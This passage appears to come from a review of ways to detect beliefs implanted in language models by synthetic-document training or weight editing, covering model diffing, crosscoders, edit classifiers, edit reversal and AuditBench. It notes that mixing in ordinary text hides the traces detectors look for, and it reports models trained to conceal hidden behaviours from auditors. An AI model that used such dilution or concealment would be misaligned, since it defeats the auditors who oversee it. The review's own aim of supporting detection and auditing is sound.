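They think the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by leaning towards baking whatever it reads. To test this, they replaced the part of the later model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the earlier model. All three models they tried then predicted the false documents less well. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the bias had been making those predictions worse.

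This explanation implies that someone could hide the traces by adding ordinary documents to the training data, and the experiments support this. The researchers kept the number of false documents at 40,000 and varied the number of ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the traces substantially. With 40,000, no agent's average grade was above two points. With 80,000, the steered model's text resembled the false documents hardly more than its normal answers did.

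Adding ordinary text also weakened belief in the false facts, but the loss was large in only one of the three models. Slocum and colleagues had used equal numbers of false documents and web pages to implant their 24 facts in a much larger model, and most of those beliefs were strong. Someone who adds ordinary text to avoid leaving an obvious trace might therefore weaken the false belief very little.

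*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) uses a more elaborate method based on a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features that can reconstruct the activations of both models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to use their capacity for what the models have in common, because the differences produced by a small change in training contribute little to the overall error. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves most of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and uses only those features to predict the difference between the two sets of activations.

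They tried this on ten models, two of which had false beliefs from SDF, about cakes and about the Kansas abortion vote. In all ten, strengthening or weakening at least one feature affected the trained behaviour. Strengthening the cake feature in the original model, which did not have the false belief, made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F.

Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a model. They measured each feature's strength in one copy as a share of its total strength in both, so 0.5 means no difference. All the shares were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature had the effects seen in the trained models. This is a good sign, but their main experiments didn't vary how much ordinary text accompanied the false documents, so it isn't clear whether dilution affects this method less.

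Knowing the subject on which two versions differ makes anchors far more efficient, although the difference alone doesn't show that anything is false. A corruption might affect one in a thousand questions overall but one in five about baking. Ten random questions about baking would have an 89% chance of exposing it, compared with about 1% for ten random questions drawn from all subjects.

Model diffing can't help if no clean version of the model exists, as when a misconception came from the original web text and is in every copy. The effects of broad training are also hard to identify from activation differences. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training left few traces or none, so a false belief picked up during such training might not stand out.

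### Traces of edits in the weights

A tester may be able to detect that someone changed a fact by editing a model's weights directly, even without an earlier copy of the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that use the model's activations and the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Edits made with some methods can be detected because the model gives the new fact an unusually high probability.

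The classifiers needed only 126 examples for training. Their scores combine the share of flagged facts that were really edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. These scores ranged from 54% to 98%, depending on the editing method, the model and the set of facts. A classifier trained on edits to one model also worked on edits to a further-trained version of that model. However, the tester must know which editing method to look for and must supply the facts to examine.

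In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a method that doesn't need a list of suspect facts. They made hundreds of edits and trained part of the model to name the new answer from the edited weights alone. For example, if an edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the output should be "Rome". This worked for 89% to 99% of new edits made with the two main editing methods, and nearly as well for kinds of fact that were not in the training examples.

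Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo edits. The methods they studied store a fact by adding a very simple matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. The edited matrix, like any matrix, can be split into a sum of such simple matrices, ordered by size. Because an edit has to be strong enough to override the old answer, it tends to be among the largest. They removed up to fifteen of the largest, which often restored the original answer.

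Two papers from 2026 suggest why the original answer can still be recovered. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of positions in the edited weights that they could set to zero to reverse many different edits. They trained this "mask" on 3,000 edits, and it made the model prefer the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases on edits outside the training set. They conclude that editing suppresses the old fact, rather than erasing it, by drawing the later layers' attention to the new one. That would also help explain why edited models so often fail to update related beliefs.

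In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the old answers without changing the weights. They learned a short prefix, either activation-like numbers or ordinary text, that goes before any question.

| Method | What the tester needs | How often the original top answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the largest components | The edited weights | 63–94% |
| A shared mask | The edited weights, and known edits for training | 60–78% |
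| A numerical prefix | Access to the model's inputs as numbers, plus known edits and the original model for training | 72–86% |
| A text prefix | Ordinary text access, plus known edits for training | 43–56% |

The figures aren't a strict ranking, because the papers used different models and editing methods. They also measure a return to the original answer, which may have been wrong. The numerical prefix may simply help a model retrieve stored facts, since it also raised average factual accuracy from 36% to 55% when Baser and colleagues used it on unedited models.

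All these results concern edits to the weights, not SDF. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves changes made by further training to future work. There is reason to doubt that the same repairs would work on SDF, because it doesn't insert one simple matrix at a known place, and an SDF model has usually learned many connected claims rather than a single new answer. The model may also have no earlier belief to recover about events after its original training ended.

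The methods for finding edits therefore work best on weight edits, where the tester needs them least because a few cross-question checks can often catch the edit.

### Training records

A developer who has kept the training data can search it for the source of a claim. A batch of 40,000 documents from one supplier that all assume very hot ovens would be strong evidence that somebody implanted the belief. Knowing whether a false answer comes from an edit also helps, as *Has this Fact been Edited?* points out. The developer can then decide whether to examine the training data or ask who has changed the model since training.

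A developer can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. If a later copy has a different fingerprint, somebody has changed it. If the fingerprints match, the weights are the same, but both versions will contain any corruption that came from the training data.

Records don't show whether a belief is true, and they are hard to search without already suspecting a particular subject. Reading the data may not be enough, because data that looks harmless, like the old bird names, can have side effects that even researchers struggle to predict.

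If the records are missing, the model can sometimes reproduce the documents it learned from. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and half from example conversations. All 56 were then trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

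Text completion was one of the best tools. The investigator gives the model the beginning of a text, outside any conversation, and the model continues it. When a helper model wrote many such beginnings, the investigator identified the behaviour in 87% of its runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, compared with 40% using ordinary conversation alone. The gains were much smaller for models trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that text completion matches the format of the synthetic documents used to train the document-trained models.

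None of the 14 behaviours is a false belief about the world, so these success rates don't carry over directly. A model that sincerely believes cakes should be baked at 450°F doesn't conceal the belief and will state the temperature when asked. The auditor's difficulty is knowing which of the model's many claims to doubt. Text completion might help the auditor notice this one if the model kept producing recipes and oven manuals with the same odd temperature, but the auditor would still have to look the temperature up.
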